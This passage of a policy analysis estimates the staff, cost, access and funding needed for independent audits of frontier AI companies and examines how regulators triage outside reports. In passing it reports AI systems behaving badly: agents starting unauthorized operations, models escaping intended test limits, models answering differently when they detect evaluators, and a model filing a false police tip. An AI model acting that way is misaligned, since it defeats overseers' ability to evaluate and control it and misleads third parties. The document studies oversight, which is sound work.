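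Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could do serious harm and a few companies dominated the market. American officials take part in every stage of aircraft certification, while private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices, which are numerous and relatively harmless. Market concentration matters because a government agency can examine a few companies itself but not thousands. The paper measures concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. For AI, it assumes two companies with 25 percent each and four with 12.5 percent, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, compared with 1,500 for American nuclear power.

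Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information or deep access to a model, such as attempts to get weapons instructions from it. They would leave standard black-box tests and most audits of management and security to private auditors under public supervision. Private auditors would also have to help if there were more audits than officials could handle.

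To estimate staffing, the paper scales the number of public auditors in each American industry to the size of the US generative AI industry, which was then $25 billion.

| Audits | Actual public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
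| Financial products, radio devices and accounting | 30 or fewer in each | Fewer than 30 |

The paper concludes that a jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public auditors if AI's risks stay high and uncertain. The aviation and medical figures support that order of magnitude. The nuclear figure is much weaker, because it was scaled up from only 40 people by a factor of 30 to 50. Industry size is also a poor guide to how much auditing is needed. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the method would quadruple every estimate, even if the same six companies trained the same number of models. Stein and colleagues call their numbers first approximations and did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well.

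Since 2024, the European Commission has gained the power to demand deep access to models, as the paper recommended for public bodies. In the United States, private groups have more access to companies than the paper envisaged, and METR and Apollo now do work that it would have given partly to officials. California has also moved toward licensed private verification. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for IVOs and another that creates a state register of AI auditors, CNBC reports.

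Governments have also bought private expertise. The UK institute hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception, and in 2025 the American institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and too slow to meet demand. Scale would benefit if governments accepted that argument. Contracts can still save a regulator time, but the regulator needs some experts on staff to judge what it is buying.

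### How many people would a round of assessments take?

Apollo's engagement gives a real unit of work to start from. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, on one broad question. A fuller examination might take four assessments of this size, for instance one each on misbehavior, misuse, security and management. At six companies, that makes 24 assessments:

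6 companies × 4 assessments × 24 person-months = 576 person-months, or 48 person-years.

One round a year would therefore need about as many people as METR employs, including its operations and policy staff. Running all 24 assessments at the same time would require 144 people for four months. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Person-years of work per year |
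|---|---|
| Base case: six companies, four assessments each, one round a year | 48 |
| Three companies | 24 |
| Ten companies | 80 |
| Two rounds a year | 96 |
| Twelve people per assessment | 96 |
| Ten companies, two rounds and twelve people per assessment | 320 |
| Six companies, but each assessment takes two people three weeks | About 3 |

The last row uses the size of METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring. Short exercises like this can find serious weaknesses, but they examine one system and can't support conclusions about a whole company. By contrast, Stein and colleagues expect some audits to need up to a dozen people for a single threat. The depth of the assessments therefore affects the total much more than the number of companies does.

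The frequency of verification matters too, because findings go out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers its study of four developers, concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation inside a company but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR expected operations that were harder to stop to become substantially more plausible within months. A regulator that relied on annual verification could therefore be using an outdated conclusion.

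Companies of this size could afford the salaries. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement, offered $285,548 to $503,116 a year. At those rates, 48 person-years would cost about $14 million to $24 million, so METR's $71 million would pay the salaries for three to five rounds.

Computing could cost more than staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. If each of the 24 assessments used that amount once, the total would be $9.6 million. If each used credits at that daily rate for 85 working days, the total would be about $136 million. Most assessments would probably not need that much computing every day, but a budget that covered only salaries could fall far short.

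The estimate leaves out several other things:

- **New tests.** EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, wants to test whether models can exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that it would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.
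- **Secure facilities.** OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside evaluators. An evaluator that studies dangerous models needs strong containment and people to watch it.
- **Checks on the evaluators.** If a second team repeated a fifth of the base-case work, as in the Gujarat experiment, it would add nearly ten person-years.
- **Everything around the assessment.** Lawyers, managers, negotiations over redactions and investigations of unexpected incidents all take time. So do the company's own employees, who have to explain their systems to the evaluators.

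### Which inputs are scarcest?

#### People without a stake in the result

People who have built frontier models know best where problems might be hidden, but most of them learned this at the companies that need auditing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also says auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents are of little use without someone to explain them (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

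An evaluator's friendships and finances can make it harder to criticize a company. Chiodo worries that evaluators with a desk and a badge will make friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls such arrangements "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees may still hold company shares they can't yet sell. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists waiting periods among its protocols. These reduce such conflicts, but they also mean fewer people can start immediately.

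A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have the talent, but that the world lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. This is persuasive for security and management audits, where established firms could move many trained people into AI work. It is less persuasive for finding out whether a training method has taught a model to deceive its developers, because few people have done that work and an accounting firm can't train hundreds of people to do it in a few months.

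#### Access to unreleased models

The companies decide who gets access. Evaluators told Axios that they often share one connection to a model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." More money could make this worse if a dozen well-funded groups had to compete for the same two or three places inside a company. A legal right of access would increase capacity more than another large donation would, provided the regulator could decide who used it.

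#### Time before a release

SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model shows how little time evaluators can get. OpenAI agreed to five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it then received only four. NPR reports that according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

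Work on the scale of Apollo's takes too long to finish between releases. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI had a newer model by early September. A four-month assessment that began in late June would have ended in late October.

One solution is to stop tying assessments to launches. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for finding misaligned models, which the company may already be using internally before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, would also test models during training, since they can do harm at that stage. Periodic assessments give evaluators time to understand a company's systems, so they could examine each new model more quickly. Models would still need a check before release for dangers that come from public use, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

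### How much could AI tools help?

AI agents could do some of the verification work. When results were easy to verify, agents in METR's study of four developers completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse at strategic judgment and at modeling an adversary. Agents could therefore write testing software and search logs for known patterns, but it would be much riskier to let them decide whether a company had arranged its records to mislead an auditor.

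The part of the job that AI can't speed up limits the savings. If AI made half of the work five times as fast and left the other half unchanged, an assessment would take 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 60 percent of the original time. The base case would fall from 48 person-years to about 29. Even if AI did its half instantly, 24 person-years would remain. Interviews, arguments about access and checking the AI's work are mostly in the half that AI wouldn't speed up.

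Checking AI agents' work can take a lot of time. Ryan Greenblatt, who used AI agents to help investigate the Hugging Face breach, said their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. An investigator who has to reread the original records to find such errors may save little time by using agents.

Using the examined company's own model creates further problems. The model may accept reasoning produced by a related model, or share that model's blind spots. It may also behave differently when it detects an evaluator. Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models gave more cautious answers when they identified the user as an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had identified the user. A company that supplies the model for free can also reduce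 access to it, and might be able to see the investigators' queries.

A competitor's model would avoid some of these problems, but few companies would let their logs pass through a rival's servers. An evaluator could instead run an open model on its own machines, inside the company's building if necessary. Open models are usually less capable, so the evaluator might also use the company's model and read the original records wherever the two disagreed. Both models can still make the same mistake, so the evaluator would also need to test them with planted incidents and random samples.

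Shared software is a less risky way to save effort. METR has published Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. With Hawk, a new evaluator can spend its first months examining models instead of building its own infrastructure.

### Who should pay?

Companies can pay evaluators directly and start at once. Anthropic chose to pay Accenture directly because it considered the work urgent, but said that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. An evaluator paid by the company may lose its next contract if it publishes an unfavorable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this concern with CNBC, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports it.

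Philanthropic funding lets evaluators avoid taking money from the companies they evaluate. METR even refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But METR has acknowledged that its free use of the companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Donors can also lose interest, and they may prefer groups that share their views on AI risk. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a whole industry of evaluators.

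Their alternative is a pooled fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, so that no company hires its own. They take the idea partly from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a fatal explosion in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first of these as an association to inspect steam boilers. Each AI company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. A large American company pays roughly that much for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

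Six companies at the bottom of that range would together contribute $57 million a year. That would pay for the base-case salaries and a moderate amount of computing, but not for the heaviest use of AI tools. Because contributions would be voluntary, a company could stop paying after a damaging report. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, set up the fund, which could give companies influence over who qualifies as an evaluator.

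A mandatory levy would raise the same money without letting companies withdraw it. Legislators would have to choose its basis carefully, because a charge on revenue would miss a company that spent heavily on research before it had customers, and a charge on capital spending might miss one that rented its chips. Stein and colleagues recommend combining industry fees with public money.

Public money doesn't depend on the companies, and METR already gets some from Britain and the EU. But a new government can cut the budget, or the current one can decide that scrutiny hurts its national industry. Government pay may also be too low to attract people who could earn up to $503,116 at METR.

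Insurers might eventually pay for some of the verification. The Fortune commentary argues that they can't price catastrophic AI risks today because no trusted outsider has assessed them. Once outsiders do, insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that accept thorough assessments. Koivula and Tlaie are more cautious because a single AI disaster could affect many policyholders at once, and they think insurers would need clear liability laws first.

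More money would accomplish little if companies could ignore the results. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that don't yet exist, and that work on evaluations draws effort away from passing those regulations. The new state laws on audits weaken the claim that no such rules exist, and METR's investigations have given legislators more evidence. The objection still applies to voluntary assessments that no authority has to act on.

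A levy combined with public money looks like the best way to fund regular assessments, as long as the body that spends the money also assigns the evaluators and has a legal right to send them into the companies. Philanthropy would still be useful for developing new methods and for investigations that a government would rather not fund.

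## Would outside reports lighten regulators' work or add to it?

If more evaluators get funding and access, regulators will receive more reports. Some will save officials weeks of searching, while others will take hours to read and contain nothing useful. In *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, expects enforcement to get easier as more information about AI systems circulates and evaluations improve. It also recommends funding more capacity inside the federal government, where officials would have to act on that information.

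### What happens to a report inside an agency?

Suppose a security researcher tells a regulator that a developer's AI agents have broken into a hospital's booking system. The table shows how the agency would handle the report at each stage.

| Step | What the regulator does | What outsiders can shorten | What requires public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Records the report and who sent it | Supply dates, logs and affected systems in a usable form | Giving the sender legal protection |
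| Triage | Judges how urgent and credible it is | Explain technical evidence; point out duplicates | Choosing which cases come first |
| Corroboration | Looks for independent evidence | Most of the work, such as comparing the hospital's logs with public traces | Little, until the evidence is inside the company |
| Demand for documents | Orders the developer to hand over its agents' logs | Say which records exist and what to ask for | Compelling an answer |
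| Decision | Rules on whether the developer broke the law | Analyze the records under contract | Fining the company or restricting the model |

A good informant can help with several steps of an investigation. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions between many entities, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. This saved the agency significant staff time.

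Outside reports help an agency much less if it lacks the legal power to demand a company's records. NTIA cites an observation by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution that many agencies can't require companies to keep data, code and models, or subpoena that material. Many also lack the skills to audit an AI system. Such an agency is likely to have trouble following up even a report with good evidence, because it can't make the company hand over documents.

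### What do the SEC's numbers show?

The SEC's whistleblower program has published figures on its tips for years. The table uses fiscal years, which end on September 30.

| Year | Whistleblower tips | From two repeat filers | From everyone else | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | Nearly $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 | $255 million | 583 |
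| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | Over $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | — | — | Over $158 million | 348 |

The two repeat filers account for the whole increase in tips from 2023 to 2024. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024), which draws on the views of former SEC officials, says the two filers have learned how to spam the system, diverting resources from real fraud. But tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in 2025, so spam doesn't explain all of the later growth.

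The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in 2025, including whistleblower tips, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*. One office sorts them all. The SEC (2024) told Senator Chuck Grassley that this office had about 44 people in April 2024, including at least 24 attorneys, and that it had processed more than 40,000 reports in fiscal 2023. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, they would have a little over two hours per report.

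The first look at each report is probably much shorter. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program* (2021) counted three full-time positions for early-stage triage, and 13 full-time and two part-time positions for the later stage. If three people handled 40,000 reports in a year, they could spend about nine minutes on each.

Some tips may never reach anyone who can use them. *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* (Sadoudi, 2026) reports that the SEC denied a whistleblower an award in February 2026 because its officials had not read the tip. The denial follows from a rule that only information that contributed to a case qualifies for an award, but it still gives other insiders a reason to doubt that anyone will read their tips.

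Paying rewards also creates work unrelated to finding fraud. After each successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, people have 90 days to claim an award. Attorneys then ask the investigators what each claimant contributed and recommend a decision. Claimants can ask for reconsideration and, after the Commission's final order, appeal a denial in court. Of the 854 final orders from October 2020 to April 2024, 549 were denials.

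A separate office of about 24 people spends much of its time on these claims. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reports that the average wait for a final decision was over a year, down from nearly four years before late 2019. An AI whistleblower office that paid rewards would need a similar team, as well as people to read tips.

Tips to the SEC rose by about 42 percent from 2023 to 2026, while its enforcement actions fell by 56 percent, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The SEC (2026) says its program now focuses on serious violations, and that the number of actions is not the most telling measure of success. The figures suggest that the agency's priorities and staff affect how much it enforces far more than the number of tips does. They don't show that the additional tips slowed it down.

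### Where do reports about AI go?

The European Union's AI Office has separate channels for reports from insiders, companies that build on a model, and the public. Alerts from its scientific panel should need less triage than messages from strangers, because people who can judge the evidence have already discussed it.

In California, the attorney general receives whistleblower reports, while the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Under SB 53, the emergency office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. A nonprofit that discovers an unreported incident can therefore submit its evidence, but that evidence may go unreviewed.

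This order of priority is understandable for a small office, since developers usually know more about their own incidents than outsiders do. But it works badly when a developer has missed or concealed an incident, which is when the state most needs outside reports.

### How many false reports get through?

In this invented example, an agency receives 1,000 reports a year. Twenty are true and serious, and the other 980 are treated as false for simplicity. A first screen passes 90 percent of the true reports and 10 percent of the false ones. The agency then looks for a second, independent source, which confirms 80 percent of the remaining true reports and 10 percent of the false ones.

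| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After the first screen | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| After independent confirmation | About 14 | About 10 | 60% |

The first screen is right 90 percent of the time, but most of the reports it passes are false because false reports far outnumbered true ones at the start. An agency that fully investigated every report that passed this screen would waste more than four in five of its investigations.

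The second source saves a great deal of work. Suppose the screen takes one hour per report, corroboration takes ten and a full investigation takes 200. Investigating all 116 reports that pass the screen would take 24,200 hours, including the screening. With corroboration, the agency would investigate only about 24 reports, and the total would drop to about 7,000 hours. If outsiders did the corroboration, the agency would save up to another 1,160 hours, less the time it spent checking their work.

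The agency saves work this way but misses nearly six of the 20 true reports. The screen rejects two, and between three and four more lack confirmation from a second source. The missed reports will probably disproportionately involve decisions made inside the company, because a second source is hardest to find for those and easiest to find for something that happened in public, such as an attack on a website.

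For this reason, the agency should not automatically close a report that nobody can confirm. In the example, about 4 percent of the unconfirmed reports are true. If a full investigation costs $50,000, it is worthwhile when investigating a true report would prevent more than about $1.3 million in damage. Many claims about dangerous AI would meet that threshold, but most claims about a missing document would not.

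#### When does a second source count?

A confirmation is useful only if true reports are more likely to receive one than false reports. In the example, they are eight times as likely, 80 percent against 10. A second newspaper that merely repeats the first one's story will "confirm" it whether or not it is true. If every confirmation were like this, all 18 true reports and all 98 false ones would pass, and officials would have more confidence in them without any more evidence.

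The Wall Street Journal's investigation of OpenAI's dismissals also appeared in the Hindustan Times, but a regulator should count the two articles as one source. The same applies to two newspapers that interviewed the same employee separately. Officials have to ask each source where its information came from and trace it to a person or record. Hugging Face's server logs and OpenAI's records of its agents were independent because each company had recorded its own side of the attack.

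### What happens when AI produces the reports?

AI can increase the number of false reports without adding any true ones. If the false reports in the example doubled to 1,960, the agency would investigate 34 cases instead of 24 and still find only about 14 true ones. Its workload would rise from 7,000 hours to about 10,900. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers already see a surge of tips because of AI, though they expect some "compelling" cases to come from it. The SEC's total for 2026 shows no such surge.

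In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in a report on its models' unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took little of anyone's time. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

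A spam filter is a reasonable defense against one such message, but stricter filters would also block some real tips. A frightened employee may write from a new account, give no name and leave out details that could identify them. That message may look much like a machine-written one to a filter. A regulator could instead ask for something hard to invent, such as the name of an internal document it could later demand from the company.

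For software maintainers, flaws have become easier to find but not easier to deal with. Clubic reported in November that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same month that VulnCheck, in a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of these flaws had a recorded fix. Some of the others may have been recent or minor, but someone still had to look at each one.

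Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers use. A maintainer who worked through the list in order of arrival would spend nearly all their time on flaws that attackers don't use. AI regulators could end up in the same position if governments paid for more testing of models but did not hire people to follow up on the results.

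### Should outsiders replace government review?

Supporters of outside verification argue that governments can't build expertise fast enough to examine frontier models themselves. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that AI companies employ most of the researchers qualified to examine the models, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She criticizes a White House proposal, still under discussion when she wrote in May, to have officials and industry executives design a system of government vetting. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding, that test models before and after release and publish the results.

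Her figures are also a problem for her own proposal, because the institutes would have to recruit from the same small group of researchers and compete with the companies' salaries.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House work on AI, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. He has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter. The proposed FRONTIER Act would instead give most of this work to licensed private verifiers.

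On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to US Senate leaders, asking Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The signers, who include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, argue that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They also want states to keep the right to add stricter rules.

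The letter also calls for mandatory independent audits, so its signers do not want officials to do all the work. The auditors would check a company against the government's standard instead of the company's own safety framework.

The case for private verifiers is strongest for technical work that governments lack the staff to do, such as reading logs and testing monitors. It is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because expertise in machine learning does not give a verifier the authority to decide that for the public.

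Government review could cause delays too. Amuse on X warns that required approval could work like a ban if only three firms qualified as assessors and each appointment took nine months. It proposes that Congress require published waiting times, written reasons for rejections and, possibly, a right to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. The newsletter is arguing against a small private market, but developers would have nowhere else to go if a single government office fell behind.

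#### Could outside help lead to budget cuts?

Legislators who see nonprofits finding problems might conclude that they can spend less on regulators. Better Markets (2025), an advocacy group for stricter financial regulation, warned that further cuts to the SEC's enforcement capabilities would "force greater reliance on private actors". The law firm Outten & Golden says the SEC has consolidated field offices and disbanded some enforcement units, and quotes a lawyer who says the agency has to "do more with less" and needs whistleblowers more than ever.

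Neither source shows that the tips caused the cuts. In both, the agency depends more on outsiders because it has fewer resources. The danger for AI regulators is that this dependence comes to seem like a deliberate strategy. An agency that has lost its own experts may take years to hire new ones.

Supporters of outside verification can reply that good reports give public staff more to do. In the base-rate example, the outsiders' work leaves about 24 cases that need an official with legal powers. A legislature that could see how many of these cases were waiting would find it harder to claim that the agency was overstaffed. The FRONTIER Act would also add public capacity by creating an office in the Commerce Department to license and supervise the verifiers.

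Legislators could reduce the risk further by giving the regulator money that doesn't depend on the annual budget. The SEC pays its whistleblower awards from a fund financed entirely by penalties on violators, so the awards don't compete with salaries. The fund held about $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025. But it doesn't pay the people who triage tips, so a similar fund for AI would have to cover them too.

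### How could regulators reduce the load?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines how nine American industries report accidents and other incidents. It finds that a reporting system rarely succeeds at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. Aviation separates the two by letting pilots and other staff send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the senders' names. NASA has received more than 2 million of these reports since 1975, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone.

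Sending near misses to a body like this would keep many reports out of an AI regulator's queue. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82 percent caused none. A regulator handling every incident, instead of only those that caused major harm, would have received more than 100 times as many reports.

The airline model may not work for AI, however. American railroads copied it, also working with NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines did, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

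#### Clear thresholds and standard forms

Mandatory reporting needs a clear threshold. If it is too low, officials get more reports than they can handle, and if it is vague, companies look for ways to avoid reporting. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

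A standard form would speed up triage by asking for the same facts each time. These might include the model and version, the date, the original logs or prompts, how the sender knows, and who else has received the information. The form should separate what the sender saw from what they inferred, because a claim like "the agent uploaded this file" is much easier to check than "the company lost control of its agent".

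Wei and Heim suggest that companies report serious accidents in stages, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details and investigation results later. The AI Act already allows this for some incidents. The regulator could use the first notice to decide whether to act immediately, and the company would not have to guess at a cause before investigating.

#### Graded evidence

A regulator could grade each report by how easily officials can check it. One possible scheme has four grades.

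| Grade | Evidence | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A | A test that officials can repeat, with exact prompts and settings | Run the test |
| B | Original records, such as a victim's server logs | Demand the company's matching records |
| C | A named person's first-hand account | Interview them and request the documents they describe |
| D | An anonymous or secondhand account | Look for an independent source |

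Regulators should score a report's danger separately from the strength of its evidence. If one score combined the two, a grade A report that a chatbot swears could rank above a grade D report that someone is stealing a model's weights, even though the swearing can wait and the possible theft should get attention the same day.

#### Shared databases

Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which duplicate each other. Companies have to fill in several forms about one attack, and nobody can easily combine the results. The same could happen in AI, with states, federal agencies and the EU all collecting reports about the same companies. A shared database would let officials see when several reports describe the same incident. It could also group reports by sender, so that if someone filed thousands of tips, one official could read a sample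 instead of opening each one.

Several nonprofits already run public databases of AI incidents. Wei and Heim consider them a good start, but say they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. A government database could hold logs and confidential reports, so it would need strict limits on access. If every agency could read a whistleblower's full report, a leak from any of them could identify the sender.

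#### Deadlines for a response

Outsiders are more likely to keep sending good evidence if they learn what happened to it. The AI Office already has a deadline for answering insiders. A regulator could also set a deadline for responding publicly to outsiders' reports, stating whether it had opened an inquiry, asked the company for information or closed the report, and why. The SEC posts every final order on an award claim, so an agency can explain its decisions without naming the people involved. The regulator could also publish how many reports were waiting and for how long.

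Officials facing a deadline may be tempted to close difficult cases early, so an interim answer should count as a response if the agency explains why it needs more time. Urgent reports need a separate, much shorter deadline for reaching someone who can act. The minister responsible for Australia's Medicare portal heard about its breach a week after OpenAI's email arrived.
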